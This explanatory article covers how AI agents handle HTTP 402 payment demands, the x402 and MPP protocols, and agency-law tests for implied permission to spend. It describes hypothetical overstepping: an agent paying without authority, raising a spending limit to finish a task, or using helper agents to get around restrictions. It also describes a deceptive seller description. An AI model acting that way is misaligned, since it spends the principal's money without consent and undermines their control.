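# How AI agents should handle payment demands: HTTP 402, permission to spend and spending limits

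## What happens when an agent is asked to pay

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools and web services. A service that requires payment first can answer a request with HTTP 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered status codes that web servers return to report the result of a request (404, for example, means a missing page). The code is nearly as old as the web, but hardly anyone used it for three decades. Since 2025, companies have built payment systems for agents on top of it, so an agent with access to funds can now receive a price, pay it and continue its task without any person seeing the exchange.

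Suppose a person asks an agent for a report on their company's competitors and says nothing about paying for anything. The agent searches the web, reads the competitors' sites and starts a draft. It then requests some pricing figures from a data service, which returns a 402 with a price of $0.40. A second service has market-share estimates that would fill another gap in the draft, but they are only available to subscribers, and a subscription costs $40.

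The person in this case is the principal, for whom the agent acts and whose money it would spend. A principal can also be an organisation. Each request the agent makes to an outside program, such as running a search or fetching the pricing figures, is a tool call. To pay, the agent needs a wallet, the software or service that holds the funds or keys and signs payments for it. Both services have made a payment demand, meaning they will not deliver until they are paid. A demand may be a 402 with terms that a program can read, or just a sign-up page with a price.

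Both prices are plausible. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) gives 27 cents and $1.87 as examples of sums that merchants and card networks used to avoid, partly because of processing costs. Roberts expects more such single-item offers in place of monthly subscriptions now that agents do the buying. The same article describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent a $400 budget to build and run a social media campaign, including images and music. That agent has express authority, which is permission the principal has stated. The agent with the competitor report has at most implied authority, which is unstated permission that one can reasonably infer from the task or past dealings.

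### Pay, ask or stop

The agent can pay the $0.40 and carry on. If the principal would have agreed, the report improves for very little money. If not, the agent has spent someone else's money without permission, though the loss on a single lookup hardly matters. But the first price is a poor guide to the final bill. A hundred lookups cost $40, as much as the subscription, and an agent comparing several competitors over several years could quickly make that many. The subscription may also renew long after the principal has read the report.

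An agent can lose money even on a purchase its principal would have been happy to make. *Micro Payment Transfer Protocol (MPTP) Version 0.1* (Hallam-Baker, 1995), a proposal for small payments on the web, lists the customer's main risks as liability for a payment they never authorised, goods that do not arrive, and goods that differ from the advertisement. All three apply to an agent buying data it cannot inspect beforehand. Hallam-Baker also warned that a payment system that cannot show which party was at fault will have large customer-service costs. An hour spent disputing a forty-cent purchase costs far more than the refund.

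The agent can also report the demand to the principal and wait for a decision, which designers sometimes call surfacing. This is the wrong choice when the principal would obviously have agreed, because it interrupts them and delays the work. A one-minute question takes a dollar's worth of time from someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, more than twice the price of the figures. If the question arrives at midnight, that part of the work may wait until morning. An agent that asks about thirty small charges in one evening leaves the principal doing a good part of the job.

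An agent that stops leaves the figures out or looks for a free source, without paying or waiting. When this is the wrong choice, the principal gets a less complete report to save $0.40. The harm depends a lot on whether the agent mentions the omission. If it notes that the figures exist and cost $0.40, the principal can still buy them, though that means a second round of work. Without that note, a reader may think the comparison is missing because there was nothing to find, and base a business decision on that.

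Comparing the size of a payment with the cost of asking about it shows how much harm a mistake would do, but not whether the agent has permission, which it can lack even for a small payment. On these numbers, a minute's question costs more than $0.40 but only a small fraction of $40, so the comparison seems to favor paying the first and asking about the second. Many people would want a junior employee to behave that way.

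### A code in reserve since the 1990s

The web's own rules don't settle who decides, though they have included a code for payment almost from the start. The code's history partly explains why.

The idea predates the specification that made it official. On 15 March 1994, someone on the early web developers' mailing list asked whether HTTP had any provision for charging for documents. Raggett (1994), in *Re: http hooks for payment for services?*, answered yes. The server sends error 402 with header fields (labelled lines at the top of a message) that list the charging schemes it accepts, and the client (the program making the request) tries again with a "ChargeTo" header. Raggett added that this still needed a suitable authorisation scheme, and he also wanted a way to stop either side from later denying that it had placed or accepted an order.

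The 402 code seems to have come from Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, though the evidence is second-hand. In a message to a web payments list, Carvalho (2015) reported a conversation that day in which Berners-Lee spoke of having "scribbled down" 402, thinking that the web should carry both paid and unpaid content. Berners-Lee had expected the code to be important, or it would not have come before 403. Carvalho had built several pages behind a 402 and had run into the problem of how a client knows what to do next once it learns that it must pay.

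The specification *HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, 1997) has only one sentence on 402: "This code is reserved for future use." By contrast, its entry for 401 (Unauthorized) says that the server must send a challenge that names a way to log in, and that the client may repeat the request with credentials. The 402 entry includes no challenge, price, payee or procedure for trying again. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), still reserves the code in nearly the same words.

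People kept proposing ways to pay over the web, mostly assuming that a person would be using a browser. In Hallam-Baker's scheme, a broker kept accounts for customers and vendors, so that a customer could "surf the Web using a single payment account" and choose which terms to accept from each vendor. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, later designed the Payment Request API, a browser interface for payments. A website passes its payment request to the browser, which prompts the user to pick a payment method and completes or rejects the payment through that interaction.

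*HTTP-Payments* (Hope-Bailie, 2017), written while Hope-Bailie was at the payments company Ripple, tried to extend that design to programs with no browser window. It proposed that a 402 response carry one or more "Pay" headers, each with a payment method, an amount and an address. The client would do what the browser's user had done, "likely with no user interaction". It would discard the offers it had no means to pay and choose among the rest, either by consulting a human or by following preset rules. Then it had to attempt the payment. The procedure has no step for refusing a price the client can pay, and the draft's security section reads "TBD". The draft expired in May 2018 without becoming a standard.

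Shane Tews, in the American Enterprise Institute's *402 Payment Required*, blames the code's long disuse on primitive payment technology, the success of advertising as a way to fund websites, and the failure of any standards body to settle on one implementation. That explanation fits the record of abandoned drafts, although it is hard to tell how much each cause mattered. Meanwhile, some services used the code for their own purposes. MDN's *402 Payment Required*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, shows a 402 that reports an expired card, and notes that no browser supports the code and that real responses vary in format. An agent therefore can't be entirely sure that a 402 means "you have to pay for this."

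AI agents brought the 402 code back into use. An early revival, L402, used Bitcoin's Lightning Network for small payments (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025, *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*). The revival that caught on was x402, an open protocol that puts payment terms into the 402 response. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, launched it on 6 May 2025 with *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025), whose opening lines name AI agents among the intended users. By July 2026 the protocol had its own governing body, the x402 Foundation, with 40 members (Linux Foundation, 2026).

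A second protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), comes from the payments company Stripe and from Tempo. It treats payment as a kind of login. Its developers have taken the underlying design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the HTTP standards. A version was circulating by March 2026 as IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026). The September revision, *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), is still a work in progress. It describes 402 as a code that HTTP/1.1 reserved but nobody ever standardised for common use, and it aims to define that use.

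### Who may decide to pay

A 402 means that payment is needed, but it doesn't specify who may decide to make it. The new protocols add much of what the old entry lacked, such as the amount, the payee and the way to retry, but these are all the seller's terms. The service has no way of knowing whether the person who wanted a competitor report would be willing to pay its price, so the agent can't learn this from the response, however complete the terms are.

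HTTP's closest equivalent to a duty to tell the principal about a payment demand is a general recommendation about errors. Both the 1997 and the 2022 texts recommend that a user agent, the standards' term for any program that makes requests for someone, display whatever explanation comes with an error in the 400 range, which includes 402 but also a missing page. The recommendation concerns only what the user sees, and the user agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. Fielding's 2022 text also allows for user agents with no human present, such as household appliances and light bulbs, and accepts a line in a log file as sufficient wherever the standard requires a report.

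The people who write these documents have long argued about whether a protocol should go further. In a 2010 exchange on automatic redirects, where a server sends a program on to another address, one participant objected that a protocol should not dictate an application's user interface. Fielding replied that the disputed rule constrained the "automated continuation of a multi-request sequence", not the user interface. Paying a 402 and repeating the request is also an automated continuation, and it costs money, so the same reasoning would seem to apply. No published version of HTTP has applied it to 402 payments.

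Surfacing a payment demand to the user is therefore a design norm under discussion, not a settled rule of HTTP. The W3C has moved some way towards a principle that might imply it. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), a draft note, says that each user agent serves its user and owes that user duties, which the web community should work out through discussion. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) counts generative AI systems that "perform automated actions on the user's behalf" as user agents, and notes that web standards do not fully define how user agents behave. Neither draft's general statement of duty specifies how an agent should handle a small payment demand.

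Mayes (2026) argued in a W3C discussion that any action of real consequence, financial or medical, should have a human in the loop. Mayes would let an agent fill a shopping cart, but would review the items and pay personally. Mayes also allowed that for some tasks, such as buying black socks under $10 with good reviews, a person may accept any outcome that meets the criteria. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a human confirms an agent's action before it happens. The protocol provides cryptographic assurance that the approval is genuine and does not rely on the language model to get this right.

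Coinbase made nearly the opposite case for x402. According to Finextra's *Coinbase unveils internet payments protocol for AI agents*, the company presented the human in the loop as a bottleneck and promised that agents could pay for each call with "no human intervention". Coinbase has a point. A data service that charges a fraction of a cent per request is useless to an agent that must stop and ask each time, and the principal gains little from being asked.

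The draft from Ryan and colleagues contains some of both views. Its basic sequence runs from demand to payment to delivery without involving a person. The client itself must check that the amount is "reasonable for the resource" and that the recipient and currency are as expected. But a later passage recommends that clients, particularly browser wallets, show which site is requesting payment, require explicit confirmation from the user, and not respond to payment demands automatically. The passage uses "should", which in documents of this kind marks advice that a developer may set aside for good reason.

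The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a person can approve spending in advance. Writing about confirmation in general, Fielding says in the 2022 standard that where a rule requires the user to confirm an automated action, a choice the user made earlier, for instance in the program's settings, can be enough. On that view, the granola-bar maker confirmed her agent's purchases when she set the $400 budget, and an agent that asked her about every stock photo would only be a nuisance. The same applies to Mayes's socks. The person who wanted the competitor report set no budget and made no similar choice, so any permission to spend the $0.40 has to come from the task itself.

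## What a 402 response tells the agent

In x402, a single header of the 402 response carries the price and other payment terms. The agent's software decodes the header, has the wallet sign a payment and sends the request again. Gonzalez and Bethapudi (2026), in *402 payment required*, traced such an exchange on a small server they wrote using version 2 of the protocol. The server sells a tool that counts how often each word occurs in a text. They simulated the final transfer of money, but the messages followed the specification and the signature was genuine.

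### One x402 payment from request to receipt

The agent first calls the tool without any payment. The server answers 402 with an empty body and a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED, whose value is a long string of letters and digits. This is base64, a common way to write data as plain text, and anyone can decode it. It contains the address and a short description of the tool, followed by a list of the payments that the server accepts. The list in the trace has one entry, with these main fields:

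| Field | Value in the trace | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| scheme | exact | How the charge works: here, a fixed price |
| amount | 1100 | The price, in the token's smallest units |
| asset | 0x036C…CF7e | The token's address on the blockchain (here USDC), or a currency code for ordinary money |
| network | eip155:84532 | The blockchain on which the payment takes place |
| payTo | 0x1111…1111 | The recipient's wallet address, or a role such as "merchant" |
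| maxTimeoutSeconds | 60 | How long the client has to complete the payment |

The amount is easy to misread, because the x402 specification counts in the token's smallest units. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one US dollar, and it has six decimal places. One dollar is therefore 1,000,000 units:

1100 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0011

An amount of 1100 means $0.0011, or about a ninth of a cent. The $0.40 for the competitor report's pricing figures would appear as 400000. None of the fields gives the number of decimals, so the client has to get it from the token itself. A program that read 1100 as cents would report a price of $11, ten thousand times the actual price.

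The price also depends on the network. In the specification's list, eip155:84532 is Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value, while eip155:8453 is the main Base network, where the same 1100 units would cost real money. The agent also needs to check the scheme because, according to Coinbase's *How x402 works*, a seller can either charge a fixed price or have the buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the buyer used. If the amount is a maximum, an agent that reported it to the principal as the price would overstate the likely cost.

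If the agent goes ahead, its wallet signs an authorization that specifies the payer, the payee, the amount, a period of validity and a single-use random number. The seller can use this once, before the deadline, to move 1100 units from the agent's wallet to the payee. The agent then repeats its request with the signed authorization in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header, along with a copy of the terms it accepted.

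The server often leaves payment to a facilitator, a service that checks authorizations and submits them to the blockchain. In Coinbase's account, the server has the facilitator check the payment, does the work, and has the facilitator collect the money before returning the result, so the agent pays before it sees what it bought.

The result comes with a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header, which serves as a receipt. In the trace, it gives the payer, network, amount and transaction number and confirms that the payment succeeded, but it doesn't identify the purchase. An agent that makes forty small payments in an evening therefore needs to record what each one was for, or the principal will later have no explanation of them. The x402 documentation lists an optional extension for signed offers and receipts, which could also help in a dispute.

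Older examples of x402 look different because they carry payment data in the body of the web response. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) announced that all payment data would move to the headers. This freed the body for other content, but some tools pass only the text of a page to the model. If the server leaves the body empty, as in the trace, a model using such a tool gets no price, payee or explanation.

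### The same exchange in MPP

MPP follows the same sequence but uses HTTP's existing authentication headers. The server puts its terms in WWW-Authenticate, the header servers use to ask for a password or an access token. The client normally sends its proof of payment in the Authorization header, and the server can add a receipt to the final response.

In the September draft from Ryan and colleagues, each payment demand, or "challenge", has five required fields: an identifier, the part of the site that the charge covers, the payment method, the intent, and a base64 block containing the payment details. In one of the draft's examples, this block decodes to an amount of 1000, the currency "usd" and the recipient "acct_123". That amount would be $10 if the unit is a cent, but a tenth of a cent if it is a millionth of a dollar. The draft leaves the block's format to a separate specification for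 each payment method, so a client must know the method to interpret the amount.

The intent describes the kind of commitment the agent would make. MPP's *Protocol overview* lists three common kinds: a charge is a single payment, a session is a running payment for continued use, and a subscription is a recurring payment. If both services in the competitor example used MPP, the agent could use the intent to tell the $0.40 lookup from the $40 subscription even if it misread the prices.

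An agent can also state its preferences before it sees a price. The optional Accept-Payment header lists the payment methods and intents that the client supports and can mark some as unacceptable, so an agent could use it to rule out subscriptions. However, the header can't specify a maximum price, and a server with no matching offer may ignore it and send its usual terms.

#### 401, 402 and 403

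The draft uses 402 when the client has not paid, or when a payment has failed and the client may try again. Other HTTP login schemes return 401 for a failed login, but the draft keeps 401 for login problems unrelated to payment. A 403 means that the payment was valid but the server's policy still denies access.

These differences matter most after the agent has paid. A 403 means that another payment won't help. A 402 at that point comes with a fresh challenge, and a client that automatically pays every challenge could pay twice for the same thing. Before paying again, the client should read the error code in the body, which distinguishes, for example, an expired challenge from a payment that was too small. On the Tempo network, software from MPP's developers returns a 403 if a payment has already been used, to avoid prompting an automatic client to pay again.

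A lost connection creates a similar problem, because the client may not know whether its first attempt went through. The draft recommends that servers accept an "idempotency key", a label the client uses to mark two requests as the same. The server can then return the original result without doing the work again. In x402 this protection is an optional extension.

#### Why it is safe to ask the price

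An agent without permission to pay still needs to find out what something costs. To protect it, the MPP draft forbids servers from writing to a database, calling an outside service or creating anything in response to an unpaid request. The server may record only the challenge itself.

Suppose an agent asks a courier service to collect a parcel. Under this rule, it can submit the complete booking and receive a 402 with a price of $12, and no courier will come unless it pays. The agent doesn't need a separate price list, and it can show the principal the exact terms for this parcel and address. Coinbase's sequence for x402 should have the same result, since the server starts work only after checking the payment.

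The request is safe in that it costs nothing and changes nothing, but the seller still sees the query, including the name of any unannounced product in it, whether or not the agent pays. An agent without an account also can't see some prices, because the draft recommends that servers check any required login before they reveal that payment is due.

Payment terms can expire quickly. Those in the x402 trace last sixty seconds, which is less time than many people take to answer a message. The agent can let the first offer expire while the principal decides. If the principal approves, the agent can request the terms again and compare them with the ones the principal saw.

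### What the client has to check

A client that follows the MPP draft must check the payment's amount, recipient and currency, and that its period of validity is appropriate.

All four checks compare the demand with something the client already knows or expects, and it knows little about a new seller. The agent with the competitor report might find the usual price of such data on the seller's website or from rival vendors, but it has probably never seen the seller's wallet address. Without a list of approved payees, it could catch a charge of $400 where it expected $0.40, but it would have trouble noticing that the right amount was going to the wrong person.

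The draft also forbids clients from relying on the description, optional text in which the seller explains the payment. A malicious server could describe one price there and request another in the encoded block. The server must tie the other terms to the challenge's identifier and reject a payment if they don't match, but the draft leaves the description out of this check because it plays no part in verifying the payment.

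A language model is poorly suited to following that rule unaided. The description is a readable sentence, but the amount is encoded in base64, so a model that looks at the raw header will find the description much easier to understand than the price. It would be safer for ordinary software to decode the amount and give it to the model, or the principal, in dollars. The description can still help a person understand the offer, as long as it is presented as the seller's statement.

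The draft also advises clients, and browser wallets in particular, to get the user's explicit confirmation and not to answer challenges automatically. This advice is weaker than the rules above. It appears under "Cross-Origin Considerations", which in web security usually refers to the risk that one website triggers an action involving another, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of a web page that tries to charge a visitor's wallet. An agent running on a server is also a client, but its developer could easily conclude that the advice doesn't apply to it.

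Developers who don't read the draft may never see the recommendation to ask the user. MPP's overview repeats the four checks and warns against trusting descriptions, but it omits that recommendation. Base's *Pay for services with x402* instead has a table of status codes that tells readers to respond to a 402 by reading the header and paying. For a payment that times out, the table suggests "Retry with same or higher payment". That is risky for an agent, because the first payment may have gone through and a seller who quoted a fixed price has no obvious claim to a higher one.

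The draft's "must" rules also apply only to those who choose to implement it. In *A Server-Side Model for Gating Agent-Initiated Human-Sourced Asynchronous HTTP Tasks*, Choo (2026) noted in July that the draft was an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted. The IETF's document tracker still lists the September version as an individual submission, and it has no formal standing either.

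### When the demand arrives as a tool error

Many agents call external tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). x402 has separate rules, called a binding, for payments over MCP. Coinbase's *Charge over MCP* describes the current version. The client first calls a tool without payment, and the server returns a tool result marked as an error, with the payment terms inside. The client then repeats the call with a signed payment in a metadata field, and the server returns the real result with a receipt in another metadata field.

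Gonzalez and Bethapudi also ran their word counter this way. The web response had the status 200, which normally means success, but the tool result inside it was an error and a demand for payment. Software that checks only for 402s would miss the demand. The payment terms appeared both as structured data and as plain text for clients that can't read it.

In an earlier version of the binding, described in x402's *MCP Transport v2*, the server returned a protocol error with the code 402 and put the terms in a data field. A software problem probably explains the change. According to package documentation on Socket, the standard MCP library converted such errors into tool results and lost the data field, so the package's developers put the terms in the result itself. MPP's own MCP binding still uses a protocol error, with the code -32042 for a required payment and -32043 for one that failed verification.

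Models normally read the results of their tool calls, so an x402 price can appear in the model's context beside search results and file contents, along with whatever the seller wrote in the description. Developers generally want agents to recover from tool errors by correcting the call or trying again. The obvious way to recover from a 402 response is to pay, and a model could treat the charge as just another technical error unless its instructions distinguish payment demands from errors.

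In other set-ups, the demand never reaches the model because a client library catches the error, pays and returns only the finished result. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev for one Go version of the x402 client, "AutoPayment defaults to true". A developer who installs it without changing that setting has allowed the agent to pay on demand, within whatever cap the wallet enforces, perhaps without realising they had a choice. Instructing the model to ask before spending would have no effect on these payments, because the software makes them without consulting the model.

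Some sellers include the price in the tool's description so that a model can consider it before the first call, but that price isn't a binding quote. Coinbase's sample code for a paid report tool sets the price at $0.01 in one line and repeats it in the description in another. A seller who raised the price in the first line but forgot to update the description would charge more than the model had read.

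The amount in the demand can also be a small part of what a call will cost. Canton (2026), in *Who told the agent it could spend?*, gives the example of a tool that pays invoices. The 402 states the provider's fee for using the tool. Once the agent pays this fee, the tool settles the invoice under the payment authority the agent already has. If the fee is ten cents and the invoice is $3,000, an agent that looks only at the 402 would see a ten-cent purchase.

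### A 402 with nothing to pay

Many services return a 402 with no offer. DeepSeek's *Error Codes* lists it as "Insufficient Balance", meaning the customer's prepaid account has run out, and the remedy is to visit a page and add funds. That is a larger decision than paying for one request, because someone has to choose the amount and the money may also go to later work.

Stripe's main payment interface returns 402 for requests that fail despite valid parameters, such as when a card is declined. The MPP draft, two of whose five authors work at Stripe, forbids a server to send a 402 without a payable challenge. An agent that uses both systems will therefore see the same code with two incompatible meanings. In MDN's expired-card example, the body contains the error code "expired_card" and a suggestion to use a different card, but no price or payee.

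Other uses of 402 are less like a demand for payment. Evert Pot's *402 Payment Required* lists Shopify, which returns the code when a shop is frozen, and a Google survey service that used it for various limits. Payment problems can also produce other codes. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists an exhausted credit balance under 429, which usually means too many requests.

An agent can sort most of these cases by looking for terms that its wallet could satisfy. It should start with the headers and turn to the body only if they contain no terms:

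| What the agent receives | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| 402 with a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header | An x402 demand with a price and a payee |
| 402 with a WWW-Authenticate header of the type "Payment" | An MPP demand, or a failed MPP payment if the agent has just tried to pay |
| A tool result marked as an error, with x402 terms inside | An x402 demand over MCP |
| 402 with an X-Payment-Error header | In Base's documentation, a payment that the server rejected |
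| 402 with no payment terms, and an error code in the body | A problem with a card or an account |
| 429 with the code "credit_balance_exhausted" | In OpenAI's interface, an empty prepaid account |

A response may fit more than one row. According to MPP's comparison of the two protocols, its software can offer x402 and MPP terms on the same endpoint, and the agent then needs to pay only one of them. If the response doesn't give an amount and a payee, the agent has no price to present to its principal and can only report the error and any remedy the service names.

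The exact error code can also show whether someone has chosen to limit spending. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* gives one code for an account with no credit left and others for an organisation or project that has reached a spending limit set in its own controls. Retrying doesn't help in either case. An empty account may be an oversight that the principal would be glad to fix. But a spending limit is deliberate, so an agent with access to the billing page should not raise it to finish a task.

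A failed card payment needs similar care. Stripe's *Error handling* separates three cases: the developer should correct faulty requests, the customer may need to act on declined payments, and someone should investigate uncertain outcomes. An agent that retried in all three cases could charge a second card while the first payment was still going through.

### What no field contains

No field in x402 or MPP indicates whether the agent may spend its principal's money on a given purchase. The x402 specification lists "Client-side budget management" as out of scope. An x402 facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the wallet has enough money, the amount and dates are right, the terms match and the transfer would succeed. A payment the principal had expressly forbidden could pass all these checks, because the signature proves only that someone used the wallet's key.

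Some proposals would let a server check permission to spend separately. IETF's *Protocol 427* (2026), a draft from May, notes that an agent can hold a valid access token and still have no authority to spend. *The Delegation HTTP Authentication Scheme for Request-Bound Authority* (McGraw, 2026) would let a server require proof of that authority before acting on a request. In McGraw's example, an agent that wants to export a dataset must show that it may spend at least $2.50. The server requests this proof with a 401, and the proposal deliberately leaves 402 unchanged.

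The proof would come from an issuer acting for the principal, much like the signed mandates in other payment systems. It would show the seller that the agent was within its limits, but someone would first have to set those limits, and nobody has done so for the competitor report.

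## Whether a task carries permission to spend

When nobody has set a spending limit, an agent has to judge from the task whether it may pay. People who act for others face the same judgement, and courts have developed rules for it in the law of agency, which covers anyone acting on another's behalf, from an employee to an estate agent. The rules were made for people and companies, but they set out in some detail how a task can carry permission that nobody stated.

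### How the law infers permission

The main US reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Under section 2.01, as printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), someone has actual authority to act if, when acting, they reasonably believe the principal wants them to. The belief must also fit the principal's "manifestations" (what the principal has said or done). Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching text, warns students to check both conditions. An assistant who is sure the boss would want a bargain, but has no sign of that from the boss, has no authority to buy it.

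Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes in full, extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver delivering a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house. If the driver knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the driver's position would read it, given the circumstances.

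Suppose a manager hands an assistant the company card and asks for paper and envelopes for tomorrow's mailing. The assistant has express authority to buy the stationery. The assistant also has implied authority to pay $3 to park near the shop, because parking is part of the errand even though the manager never mentioned it. Implied authority does not cover a $200 printer on special offer, even if the office badly needs one, or the shop's $40-a-year delivery membership, even though it would take $5 off the envelopes.

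A low price doesn't guarantee authority either. In one Open Casebook exercise, a man hires someone to buy first-edition gaming books. The buyer may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends the man's unrelated claims against the seller to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court trial. The clause adds nothing to the price. The casebook cites a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a tax and estate-planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it. An AI agent that accepts a subscription's terms to reach some data could also agree to terms it has no authority to accept.

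Permission can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the assistant learns on the way to the shop that the manager has cancelled the mailing, the assistant no longer has authority to buy the envelopes.

Apparent authority, in section 2.03, depends on what the seller may reasonably believe. If the manager tells the shop that the assistant buys for the office, but privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $50, the shop can hold the manager to an $80 purchase. The shop reasonably believed, from the manager's own words, that the assistant had authority to make it. The assistant has still broken the duty in section 8.09 to stay within actual authority.

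Apparent authority therefore protects sellers but doesn't give the agent permission to spend, so an agent can't assume it may pay just because a service would accept its money. It isn't clear how far the doctrine would protect a seller in an x402 payment, who may see only a wallet address and know nothing of what the principal said or did. This uncertainty mainly affects who bears the loss afterwards.

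### An AI agent in the assistant's place

Strictly speaking, this law does not apply to software. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency and business organisations, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition likewise requires two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other. But the law's test can still be applied to a model by asking what a reasonable person with the same information would conclude about the principal's wishes, whether or not the model has beliefs.

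Under Section 2.02, agents must read their instructions in light of their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally for the principal. A human assistant who reads instructions too broadly may have to repay the money or may lose their job. An AI system has no money or job to lose, so the principal has less assurance that it will read instructions carefully.

#### Signs of permission

An agent is more likely to have permission for a small payment than a large one. Most people who ask for a competitor report would be annoyed if it lacked the main rival's prices because the agent hadn't spent forty cents, and a reasonable agent can take that into account. But neither section 2.01 nor section 2.02 exempts small amounts, so a low price alone doesn't give an agent permission. An assistant whose manager has said to use up the old envelopes has no authority to buy even one new one.

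Past practice is better evidence, provided the principal knew about it. If the principal approved a similar lookup last month, or saw the charge and asked for another report of the same kind, the agent has some reason to think it may pay again. It can infer much less if the principal never looked at the wallet. Even a principal who did look may have learned little, since the standard x402 receipt doesn't identify the purchase. A lack of complaints about unexplained transfers, even many of them, is therefore weak evidence that the principal approved of the purchases.

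A funded wallet shows that somebody expected the agent to pay for something. How much more it shows depends on who put the money there and why.

#### Reasons for doubt

The petrol example works because everyone knows that delivery vans need fuel, but there is no shared understanding that web research requires payment. Most of the web has been free to read for three decades, so a person who asks for a competitor report could reasonably expect to pay nothing beyond the cost of the agent. That may change as paid lookups become common.

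Models can also read an instruction too broadly or too narrowly. Taken literally, "Get everything you can on their pricing" would cover buying every dataset on the market. An agent told not to take out any subscriptions could still buy a hundred single lookups for the same $40.

Speed makes such mistakes worse. A human assistant returns to the office after buying something, so the manager can object before the next errand, but an AI agent can make a hundred payments before anyone sees the first. Under the Restatement, authority depends on what the agent believes at the time of each act. Permission for the first lookup therefore need not extend to the hundredth, though an agent that considered each $0.40 charge separately would approve them all.

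AI agents also pass parts of a task to other agents. Section 3.15 allows a human agent to appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and a subagent can hardly have more permission to spend than the agent that appointed it. If an agent divides its research among ten helpers and each spends $3 because it considers that amount trivial, the principal pays $30.

Finally, an agent can usually ask its principal. Before mobile phones, an assistant in a shop had to guess what the manager wanted, and the manager had to accept that. An agent can send a message within a second, and a reasonable person who can easily check has less excuse for guessing, even though replying takes some of the principal's time.

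### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should interpret people's wishes. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that a model must use good judgement while staying "faithful to human intent and oversight" when its instructions don't cover a case. An unexpected 402 is such a case.

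The revision supports some use of past practice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. However, Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new texts, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), notes that the model should not overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of a request. If a user approved a $0.40 lookup last month, that is therefore decent evidence that they would approve another lookup, but poor evidence that they would approve a subscription.

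In the passage most relevant to implied permission, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should consider what a user would want on reflection. The model may raise this with the user, but it must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. Applied to payments, this rule would prevent an agent from treating a payment as approved just because it is sure the principal would agree.

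An agent can still have implied authority to spend. The Restatement bases authority on what the principal has said or done, so the agent's prediction of what the principal wants has to start from there. A manager who sends someone to a shop in the city centre has in effect accepted the parking fee. A person who asks for a report has perhaps accepted the ordinary costs of producing one, but those are much harder to identify.

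The new Model Spec also says that the model should check with the user when it finds a new opportunity the user might want. The $40 subscription fits that description. Another principle, "Control and communicate side effects", now applies by default unless the user explicitly overrides it. If a payment counts as a side effect of research, an agent should control and report it unless the user has explicitly said otherwise. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved this principle down from the level reserved for its firmest rules.

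One rule that remains at that level requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary. An agent therefore couldn't excuse a payment by saying it thought the money wasn't real. The new text also includes a note against using delegation to get around restrictions, which would cover an agent that has a helper make a purchase the agent isn't allowed to make.

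Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a similar approach to unclear instructions. Claude should identify "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want", according to a line quoted in TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises Claude's constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics* (2026). In one of the constitution's examples, an operator (a business that builds a service on Claude) has set the model up to answer customers' questions about one software product. If a customer asks a general coding question, Claude can typically help, because the operator would probably want that too.

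This is partly a question about spending, because the operator pays for the text that Claude processes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz doubts that such an operator wants to pay for generic coding help, but would mostly answer anyway because the operator could have ruled it out and didn't. That reasoning is weaker for the competitor report, because the operator chose Anthropic and expects a bill for every conversation, while the person who wants the report has never heard of the data service and may not know that such charges exist.

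Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document centred on human control and meant to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed it would leave the pricing figures out of the report if its principal had forbidden spending. The code offers less guidance when the principal has given no rule about spending.

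These documents describe developers' aims, but their models may behave differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mentions some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A company that builds a purchasing agent on one of these models would be wise to choose its own rule about implied permission, and there are broadly three options.

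### The funded wallet as permission

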